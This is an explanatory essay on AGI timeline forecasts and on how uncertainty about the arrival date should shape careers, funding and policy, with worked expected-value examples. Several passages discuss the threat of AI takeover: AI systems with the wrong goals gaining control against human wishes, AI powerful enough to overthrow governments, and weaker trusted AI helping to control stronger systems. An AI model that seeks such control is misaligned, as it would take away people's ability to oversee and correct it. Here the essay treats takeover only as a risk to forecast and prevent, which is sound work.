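# How beliefs about near-term AGI bear on action, policy and worry

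## What AGI timelines are and what forecasters now say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. A short timeline, as the term is now used, puts much of its probability on about the next two to five years. A broad timeline spreads its probability over many years, so both early and late arrival remain credible. Governments, companies, students and savers make plans whose value depends on when AGI arrives, and even people with similar timelines disagree about what to do.

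### The choice of milestone

Forecasters use the term AGI for different levels of ability, and the date they forecast depends on the level. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it from the valley and prepare for it, but once they are in thin mist they can't agree on whether they have entered it. Ord thinks AI may already be in the mist. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current systems count as AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but grants that the point is debatable.

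Ord therefore forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. These could arrive years apart, and each would be hard to date even in hindsight, but Ord uses them because they mark the point by which most plans need to have had their effect. In 2023 three forecasters estimated the date for a more precise threshold, AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Any such estimate depends heavily on the last and hardest jobs, which may have little to do with the dangers or benefits that make the date matter.

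The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines narrower milestones on the way to AGI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Next comes automated AI research, when AI systems do the work of AI researchers without human help. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this stage roughly where a company would rather have AI systems and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group uses "AGI" only for a later milestone, when AI can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

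One of the main disputes in the field is how much time will separate the last two steps, automated AI research and AGI. In the group's model, reaching AGI only takes more AI research, which the automated researchers would do quickly. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disagrees in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, noting that people with long timelines expect a bottleneck between the two steps, such as the need to collect data in fields other than AI research. If they are right, evidence that AI research is speeding up is a reason to expect automated research sooner, but it is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Two people could then agree on 2027 for automated research and still differ by a decade on AGI.

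In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds milestones that have more to do with control than with ability. They include the first large effect on the physical world and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone planning to prevent a disaster has to act before the point of no return, which could come before or after AI passes any particular test of ability.

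### Reading a distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project and a leading figure among people with short timelines, publishes full probability distributions. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for when AI will reach the level of top human experts. The most likely year was 2028, and the median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

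The mode and the median differ because the curve has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive earlier than now, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it by decades. Kokotajlo therefore gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the most likely year. Under the same curve, the chance of arrival was 28% in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65% chance of being wrong.

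Quoting a single year hides the uncertainty in a forecast. Ord observes that most people would take "four years" to mean roughly three to five, when the underlying forecast gives a 10% chance to the coming year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away. Many news outlets similarly treated *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

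Some of the width comes from inputs that nobody can measure well. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, sets out a simple method for dating the Automated Coder. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and suppose that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. The wait until *u* reaches the level of an Automated Coder, *U*, is then

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)] months.

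Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Reaching the target would then take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date in the spring of 2028. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. But Kokotajlo also treated 1.04 as a rough lower bound on the present speed-up, and with that figure and the 5-month doubling time, the same formula gives the spring of 2030. Uncertainty about the present speed-up alone therefore moves the date by two years. It is also uncertain whether the trend will hold and how long the later steps will take.

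### The revision of November 2026

Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve is already out of date. In April his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all said they expect automated AI research to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That whole range is above the 27% chance of arrival by 2028 in Kokotajlo's earlier curve.

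The biggest cause was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues worked out that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then projected the trend forward in several ways and got dates for automated AI research ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

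The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Until August the group had not settled whether its forecasts included that assumption, so some of the apparent shift from the earlier curve could reflect a change in the question. The authors also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought errors very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

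### The spread of views

Before ChatGPT was released in 2022, people with short timelines expected AGI in perhaps 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines did not expect it within 30. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has pointed out that many who now defend "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his AGI forecast in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) both report it. In November 2026, Digg reported the forecast of Shane Legg, another co-founder. Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November, and Patel's *AI researchers debate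 what we should do next* (2026) gives both their figures. The latest dates come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports them.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
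| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Over 50% before 2028; provisional estimate 65% | Digg |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years | Kanchwala |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
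| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | 10–20% over the next three years | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Toby Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead | Ord |
| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes this century | Forecasting Research Institute |
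| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes this century | Forecasting Research Institute |

Differences in definition explain only part of the spread. Hassabis gives an early date even though his idea of AGI is demanding. To pass the proposed "Einstein Test", an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Legg's milestone is much easier to reach. The panel's is strict in another way, since AI would not meet it if good professionals still did better in even one occupation.

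Kokotajlo and Erdil, by contrast, disagree about the world. Erdil traces their disagreement to the idea of a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the stock of computer chips and human-produced data stays fixed, but better AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, which yields still better AI. The loop might multiply efficiency many times before it stops, which could produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to justify high confidence, while Kokotajlo thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot once AI research is fully automated.

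The panel's late dates deserve some discount, because its members answered months before the METR report and forecasters like them have a poor record on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. However, Todd scored near-term predictions, and someone who misjudges the next 18 months of AI can still be right about a later obstacle.

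Ord concludes from the disagreement that nearly everyone should hold a broad timeline. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must assume that many equally informed people are mistaken, and those people often hold broad distributions themselves. Someone who has studied the arguments closely might reasonably defer to others less than Ord recommends. But even the November revision puts at least a third, and perhaps two thirds, of the probability on 2028 or later.

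### What a date leaves open

When AGI will arrive and how badly it might go are separate forecasts. Patel opened the debate by describing Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected this, saying the prediction was that people would probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless the companies slowed down substantially. The chance of such an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, depends on the systems' goals and people's actions as well as on when the systems arrive. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a forecast that comes close to combining date and danger. In an interview described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.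 That forecast still covers only what AI would be able to do, and leaves open whether it would do it.

How much a person can do about AGI, and how they feel about it, are both separate from when they expect it to arrive. Someone might expect it in 2028 and have no way to affect it, or expect it in 2045 and be well placed to start a research field that will matter by then. Worry here means repeated anxious thought about a possible bad outcome. A person can worry about an outcome, judge it likely, or prepare for it without doing the other two.

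Three common claims about near-term AGI depend on how its expected date bears on policy, worry and action. The first is that if AGI is near, present policies need little change. This draws a conclusion about what governments and individuals should do directly from the date. The second is that nobody can influence when AGI arrives, so it is not worth worrying about. This assumes both that the date is beyond anyone's influence and that it is always pointless to worry about things nobody can influence. The third is that people who confidently expect AGI soon cannot be taking its risks seriously, given how they act. Judging this claim requires knowing what someone who took the risks seriously would do differently.

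## How a range of possible dates enters a decision

Someone with a broad timeline still has to choose a plan today, before learning which date is right. The standard method for such choices is to work out how much good a plan would do under each possible outcome, multiply by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. Here the outcomes are arrival dates, so the value of a plan is

*V* = Σ *p*(*t*) × *L*(*t*),

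where *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives in year *t*, *L*(*t*) is the plan's leverage in that case, meaning how much good the effort does if AGI arrives then, and Σ is the sum over all years.

A timeline supplies only the probabilities, while leverage depends on the plan and on the person carrying it out.

### Two plans and a break-even point

Suppose someone must choose between two plans. The quick plan yields 1 unit of good no matter when AGI arrives. The slow plan yields 3 units, but only if AGI takes more than five years. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within five years, the slow plan has an expected value of 3(1 − *p*) units, so it is better than the quick plan when *p* is below two thirds.

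Planning around the median can give the wrong answer here. Someone whose median is four years away might reject the slow plan because AGI will probably arrive first. But the chance of arrival within five years might be 55%, in which case the slow plan would be worth 1.35 and would still be the better choice.

Now suppose that effort counts triple if AGI comes early, perhaps because so few people will have worked on the problem by then. The quick plan is now worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while the slow plan is still worth 3(1 − *p*). The break-even chance falls to 40%. More generally, if the slow plan yields *k* units and early worlds count *w* times as much as late ones, the slow plan wins as long as *p* is below

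(*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1 + *w*).

At a 50% chance of early arrival, the slow plan scores higher without the extra weight (1.5 to 1) and lower with it (1.5 to 2). A person could therefore switch plans without changing their forecast. Much of the argument about whether to act on short timelines is about the size of that weight, *w*.

### Long projects under a broad timeline

Ord applies this reasoning to writing books in *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026. After finishing *The Precipice*, a book about risks that could end humanity's future, Ord thought there was no time to write another. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including planning, the contract, writing, publication and a year or more for readers to take it up. But Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only 1 in 5, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have if timelines were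 no concern.

A 20% discount often leaves the ranking of someone's options unchanged, because the best option is commonly several times better than the next. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. Such options include doctorates, career changes, new organisations and new research fields. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, one researcher, Allan Dafoe, was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both projects succeeded, so they show how large the benefits can be but not how often to expect them.

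The discount depends on the forecast. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, which has a median of 2030, a book begun that year would more likely than not appear too late. It would lose more than half its expected value and be worth writing only if it were more than twice as good as the author's best quick alternative.

Late arrival would also change which plans work. If transformative AI comes in 2028, it will probably come under the same American president and from the same companies as today. By 2035, today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, China may have its own advanced chip industry or control of Taiwan's, and unemployment may have made AI a dominant political issue. Ord therefore advises people planning for late dates to rely less on the particular people and companies now in charge, and to stay open to policies that are politically impossible today. He also advises them to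 avoid statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for years, and to spend less time on daily AI news.

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date they like best. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that credible too. The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty clears, which probably won't happen until transformative AI arrives, when only the bluntest responses will be left. Choosing to wait therefore gives policymakers very little influence over the outcome if AGI comes early.

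*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also rejects waiting for experts to agree, since they may keep disagreeing until events settle the matter. It recommends preparations that would help in many scenarios, such as safety testing that AI companies can expand as their systems improve. Many of these preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, so the paper recommends starting immediately and giving priority to whatever people can do quickly.

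How much to prioritise early dates depends partly on what everyone else is doing. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to put more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone warrants, because the world is least prepared for them. But Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too heavily on early scenarios. In a January reply to Toby Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* (2026), Ord described their efforts as "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet" on early arrival. By March Ord was less sure, noting that it is hard to know what the whole community is working on.

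### Why effort may count for more if AGI comes early

In a reply to Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt agrees with Ord that timelines should be broad. They disagree partly about probability, since Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five.

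In the two-plan example, with Greenblatt's 50% chance of early arrival, the slow plan beats the quick one unless early worlds get extra weight. With Ord's 20%, the slow plan wins by 2.4 to 1.4 even if early worlds count triple. A case like Greenblatt's therefore needs both a substantial chance of early arrival and greater leverage if it happens.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out one reason to expect safety work to have greater leverage if AI comes early. When nobody knows a problem's difficulty to within several orders of magnitude, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of effort is therefore proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the effort the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. If AI comes late, more people will have worked on safety, and each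 will have made less difference.

Cotton-Barratt compared work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The ratio of their values is

[*p*(soon) / *p*(later)] × [*n*(soon) / *n*(later)] × [*r*(later) / *r*(soon)],

where *n* measures how relevant today's work will be when the time comes. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. Their median for the probability ratio was 0.22, so they thought early arrival much less likely. But they judged work on the early problem 1.5 times as relevant, and they expected the later problem to receive 10 times the resources. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, which made work on the unlikely early scenario about three times as valuable.

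A second model reversed the result, making work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. In this model, work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the effort so far leaves total effort 1% higher from then on. The later problem's extra years therefore don't reduce the value of working on it today, because today's contribution grows along with everyone else's. The early problem was still more neglected, with a third as much past work, but that only partly made up for its lower probability.

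Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models and recommended a mix of work aimed at both periods. The estimates behind the models were few and varied widely. One researcher thought the later problem would receive only 1.4 times the resources, and with that figure even the first model favours later work by about two to one. The reasoning still applies today, but the numbers do not, because both sides of the current debate would mostly fall within Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period.

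Greenblatt adds that people can aim their work better when less will change before AGI arrives, and that they tend to think more clearly about near and concrete problems. Greenblatt also expects work designed for short timelines to be more useful if AGI arrives late than work designed for long timelines would be if it arrives early.

The two-plan example already assumes that work transfers fully, because the quick plan yields its full unit in late worlds too. If it yielded nothing there, the break-even chance with triple weight would rise from 40% to 50%. How well work transfers probably varies a lot. Researchers who join the field for an urgent project can move to other problems later, but a campaign built around a particular company or president may be worth little by 2035.

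Greenblatt's main doubt is about work to make the future better, as opposed to preventing disaster. The conclusion might change if that work deserved a large share of people's effort and had more leverage on long timelines. Greenblatt did not accept either condition but was very unsure about both.

### The value of the future after a takeover is averted

MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss that doubt in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a permanent dictatorship follows. An estimate of leverage therefore has to include how well the future would go after a takeover is averted, which may depend on when AGI arrives.

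They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research:

- **2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, in a world much like the present one. Governments use little AI and have no binding international agreement on it. Progress then accelerates sharply, mostly through better software, and one company or government might gain enough of a lead to dominate all others.
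- **2035.** America probably still leads, but China might, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken the current front-runners. Institutions have had years to get used to AI at today's level or above. The acceleration is probably slower.
- **2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. People working on safety have had two more decades to learn and to gather resources. The acceleration is probably slower still, which might leave a long period when people can put human-level AI to work on the remaining problems.

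Let *S* be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and *V* the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then *S* × *V*, which people can raise in two ways. Reducing the risk of takeover has a *takeover impact* of Δ*S* × *V*, where Δ*S* is the reduction in risk. Improving the future that follows, for example by preventing coups that use AI, has a *trajectory impact* of *S* × Δ*V*, where Δ*V* is the improvement. A given reduction in risk is therefore worth more when *V* is high, and a given improvement in the future is worth more when *S* is high.

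MacAskill and Taylor compared *V* across the three dates by treating it as the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future. Each of them separately estimated the probability of each of four conditions for getting there, given that the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the four probabilities.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
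| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, *V* | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Both found the 2035 future the most valuable, 30–50% more valuable than the 2027 future and 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one. Taylor's reasoning about the first condition shows why the middle date might be best. For 2027, Taylor gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over all other countries, with a 22% chance of a coup if it did. China had a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% chance that a tiny group would then take control. The combined risk is about 24%. For 2035, Taylor lowered the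 American coup risk to 10% because of more preparation and slower acceleration. For 2045, Taylor put that risk lower still but raised China's chance of a decisive lead to 50%.

However, the first condition accounts for little of the difference between 2027 and 2035, since it makes the 2035 future only 5–8% more valuable. Nearly all the rest comes from the table's estimates about people's values and their ability to reflect, both of which Taylor describes as "illegible guesses". The comparison with 2045 also contains a small error. Taylor's four probabilities for that date multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower the upper estimate from about 90% to 75%.

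MacAskill and Taylor do not put much weight on their numbers. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the short timeline look best. They first expected the longest timelines to give the best futures, but changed their minds after considering how much more influence China might have. They mainly want others to adopt the practice of counting *V* at all.

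#### Researchers and funders

If *V* is 30–50% higher in 2035, someone who could reduce the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would have more leverage in 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once may well meet this condition. Skilled people would be the scarce resource on a short timeline, because there wouldn't be time to train many more.

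If AGI arrived by the end of 2027, money would be less scarce, because funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by then. New organisations need time to start up, and new researchers need training. With more years, funders could build up gradually, and during a slow acceleration they might be able to hire large numbers of AI workers for safety research. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

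Funders planning for AGI in 2035 need not hold on to their money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a 2022 paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, used a formal model to recommend that funders spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Strategies that did well across many scenarios also involved faster spending. The model dealt poorly with research the funders don't control, which matters more the longer the timeline.

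Longer timelines also allow resources to grow. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But on Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns, a funder gains from waiting only if its resources grow faster than the total effort going into the problem. If governments take up AI safety in the meantime, a larger fund could make less difference than a smaller one would now.

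MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future after a takeover has been averted should plan for 2045. They expect *S* to be higher on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and slower progress will give weaker, trusted AI systems more time to help control stronger ones. One counterargument is that today's AI may be unusually safe, because it picks up a detailed understanding of human values from human writing, which a later kind of AI might lack.

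They could not tell whether Δ*V*, the improvement people could make, would be larger or smaller by 2045. People should understand the problems better by then. But those who now worry about AI risk have close ties with the leading companies, and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

### Weighing the reasons for a particular person

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gathers the reasons for acting on early and late dates. In favour of early dates, Delaney repeats the points about neglect and predictability and adds that preparing for them keeps options open. If AGI comes later than people prepared for, they have time to make a new plan, but if it comes earlier, they may not. This argument is weaker for projects whose steps take many years and must happen in order, such as building a movement, because nobody can rush them at the end.

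That is one of Delaney's reasons for acting on later dates. Another is that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. People who think the Trump administration is unlikely to accept AI safety regulation may also see better prospects under a later government. Delaney adds that the very best futures may need a slower transition, but gives the same caveat as MacAskill and Taylor about the growing influence of authoritarian states.

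Delaney also argues that people who think catastrophe unlikely should focus on early dates, because most of the danger lies there, and that people who think it very likely should focus on late dates, because those are the worlds in which humanity has a chance. Both arguments follow from the logistic success curve, although they seem to conflict. In this model, which Delaney mentions, effort raises the chance of success slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. If the chance of success is *s*, the effect of a little more effort is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when *s* is 50% and 0.09 when *s* is 10% or 90%.

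Suppose an optimist gives humanity a 50% chance of success if AGI comes early and 90% if it comes late, while a pessimist gives it 10% and 50%. The optimist has nearly three times as much leverage if AGI comes early, and the pessimist has nearly three times as much if it comes late. Greenblatt's claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage therefore holds for the optimist but not for someone who thinks early AGI would almost certainly be a disaster.

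Delaney finds the reasons for favoring early dates somewhat stronger and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AGI has arrived. That date was around the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve and would be some time in the early 2030s on Ord's. The rule is easier to apply than estimating leverage for every year, but it shares the weakness of planning around a single date. In the two-plan example, someone following it would drop the slow plan once the chance of early arrival passed 30%, whether that plan yielded 3 units or 30. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and accepts that, in theory, people should weigh their effect across all dates.

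The advice also has to vary with the person. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and secondary-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. A student can do little in the next two years, while an AI developer's employee might lose access to the important decisions if AGI takes ten years.

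### A master's degree, calculated four ways

Trevor Levin, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses an example in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* (June 2026) to show how much the answer can depend on the method. A student is deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into a policy job. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, and make no difference after that.

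The simplest method uses only the median arrival date. If transformative AI arrives then, at the end of 2033, the student gets seven years of ordinary work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it. Both equal seven years of ordinary work, so the options tie. When Levin used a full distribution of arrival dates instead, the degree came out slightly ahead.

Levin then replaced the arrival date with *decision importance*, the share of the most important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. Some of these decisions may come before AI reaches a given level of ability, and others years afterwards, when people are deciding how to use it. Levin took the shares from a conversation with Greenblatt: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Through 2036, the student who starts work at once covers 60 points of importance. The student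 with the degree misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 times the remaining 45, for a total of 63.

Levin's last step adds leverage, counting effort before 2029 as three times as valuable as effort in 2029–2036, and effort after 2036 as a third as valuable. Rescaled to total 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student who starts work now covers about 87 points by the end of 2036, compared with 61 for the student with the degree. To make up the difference, the degree would have to double the student's yearly effect.

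Levin warns that the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. But the reversal does not depend on their accuracy, because the degree was only narrowly ahead before. Starting work now comes out ahead if effort before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as effort in the following eight years. Even with no extra weight on early effort, it comes out ahead if the share of important decisions made before 2029 is 18% instead of 15%, with the other shares reduced in proportion.

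The degree may still be a good choice for some people. The calculation assumes that the two years of study have no effect on AI outcomes and that the student could get a useful policy job immediately. Levin also considers a degree a fairly flexible investment, since it remains valuable in many scenarios where AGI arrives late. Research designed for a late arrival is riskier because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

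As the expected date gets closer, fewer plans can work in time. Nikola Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. In November Jurkovic argued that most people doing nontechnical work on AI safety were pursuing plans that would take too long, and should switch to ones that could produce results within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic recommended pressing AI companies to slow down voluntarily, lobbying California for a law or executive order and, if a much more serious AI incident occurred, lobbying the federal government.

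If Jurkovic's forecast is right, a two-year project that would have counted as quick in January 2026 would probably finish too late. But a law that has to pass within a year may be unlikely to pass, which lowers the plan's expected effect. Even someone who accepts the forecast therefore has to compare a slim chance of influencing an early AGI with a better chance of influencing a late one.

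## When a new forecast, or a missed one, should change the plan

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Someone who already has a plan has to decide which revisions to act on and how much effort to spend keeping up with them. Both decisions depend on the value of information, which is how much a person can expect learning something to improve their choice.

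### What a better forecast is worth

The earlier choice was between a quick plan and a slow plan that works only if AGI takes more than five years, with effort counting triple if AGI comes early. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the quick plan is worth 1 + 2*p* and the slow plan is worth 3(1 − *p*).

| Chance of early arrival | Quick plan | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
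| 30% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Someone who puts the chance at 30% should choose the slow plan. Suppose they could commission a study that would move their estimate to 20% or 40%, with each result equally likely. At 20% the slow plan is still better, and at 40% the two plans tie. Neither result makes the quick plan better, so the study can't improve their decision.

Now suppose the study will move their estimate to 10% or 50%. At 10% they would keep the slow plan, worth 2.7 units. At 50% they would switch to the quick plan and get 2 units instead of the slow plan's 1.5. With the study they can expect 2.35 units on average, compared with 2.1 without it, so the study is worth 0.25 units.

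If this person could learn for certain whether AGI will come early, they would get 3 units either way, which is 0.9 more than they can expect now. They should therefore never give up more than 0.9 units, in money or delay, to improve their forecast.

If the person has already started the slow plan, and dropping it would waste half a unit of good, they should switch only if the quick plan is better by more than half a unit. That raises the break-even chance from 40% to 50%. A revision from 30% to 45% would then not justify switching, although someone choosing for the first time at 45% should take the quick plan.

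### Whether precise timelines matter

Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that moderate differences in timelines don't matter much for what to do. On this view, people with a 6-year median and people with a 15-year median should act similarly, but strategy should change substantially if the chance of fully automated AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%. Greenblatt would leave most disagreements about timelines unresolved, and argue hard about them only when there seems to be more than a 25% chance that the date is under two years away.

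The two-plan example supports this for some projects. If we assume for simplicity that the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 6-year median implies a 29% chance of arrival within three years, and a 15-year median implies 13%. If the slow plan needs three years, it is the better choice in both cases, although a rise from 20% to 50% would reverse that. But if the slow plan needs five years, the same medians imply chances of 44% and 21%, which are on opposite sides of the break-even point. The difference between the medians could therefore decide whether someone should start a doctorate or found an organisation.

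A change in the forecast matters even more for projects that take decades. Some people hope to use genetic methods to raise human intelligence, so that more capable researchers can work on making AI safe. A supporter of this work reports that funders have turned it down because they think AGI is coming too soon. If the work needs 20 years, it keeps 10% of its value when the chance of AGI within 20 years is 90%, and 60% when the chance is 40%.

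Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In 2025 Elmore argued that if every new forecast changes someone's plan, the plan is too fragile and they should find a better one. A call for a pause, by contrast, makes sense under a wide range of dates. Elmore had seen people give up projects that might do the most good in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. They treated work as worthless unless they finished it by the median forecast date for AGI, even though a project can do good before it is complete and, under that forecast, AGI is as likely to arrive after the median date as before it.

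Switching costs are a good reason to take Elmore's complaint about abandoned projects seriously. The broader advice to choose plans that work on any date is weaker. In the example, the quick plan yields one unit of good whenever AGI arrives, but at a 30% chance of early arrival its expected value is half a unit lower than the slow plan's. A person who wanted to limit their possible regret would still choose the quick plan, because they could lose at most 2 units by choosing it wrongly, compared with 3 for the slow plan. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview, Ord calls it a mistake to choose a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact.

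An OpenAI employee who worked on AI policy made a similar case in a 2022 blog post, *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*. Surveys and statements from leading researchers had already shown that many experts thought AGI was plausible this century, and the author doubted that more evidence of the same kind would persuade the remaining sceptics. The author also thought that most of the necessary work was the same on any realistic timeline, including better risk assessment, serious regulation, coordination between AI developers, and getting competent people into companies and governments.

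The author argued partly from experience. Between 2020 and 2022, colleagues at OpenAI correctly expected large improvements in AI's ability to generate language and images, but this didn't help them prepare much. They still had to analyse the risks of each system once it existed, and they could not have anticipated some of those risks.

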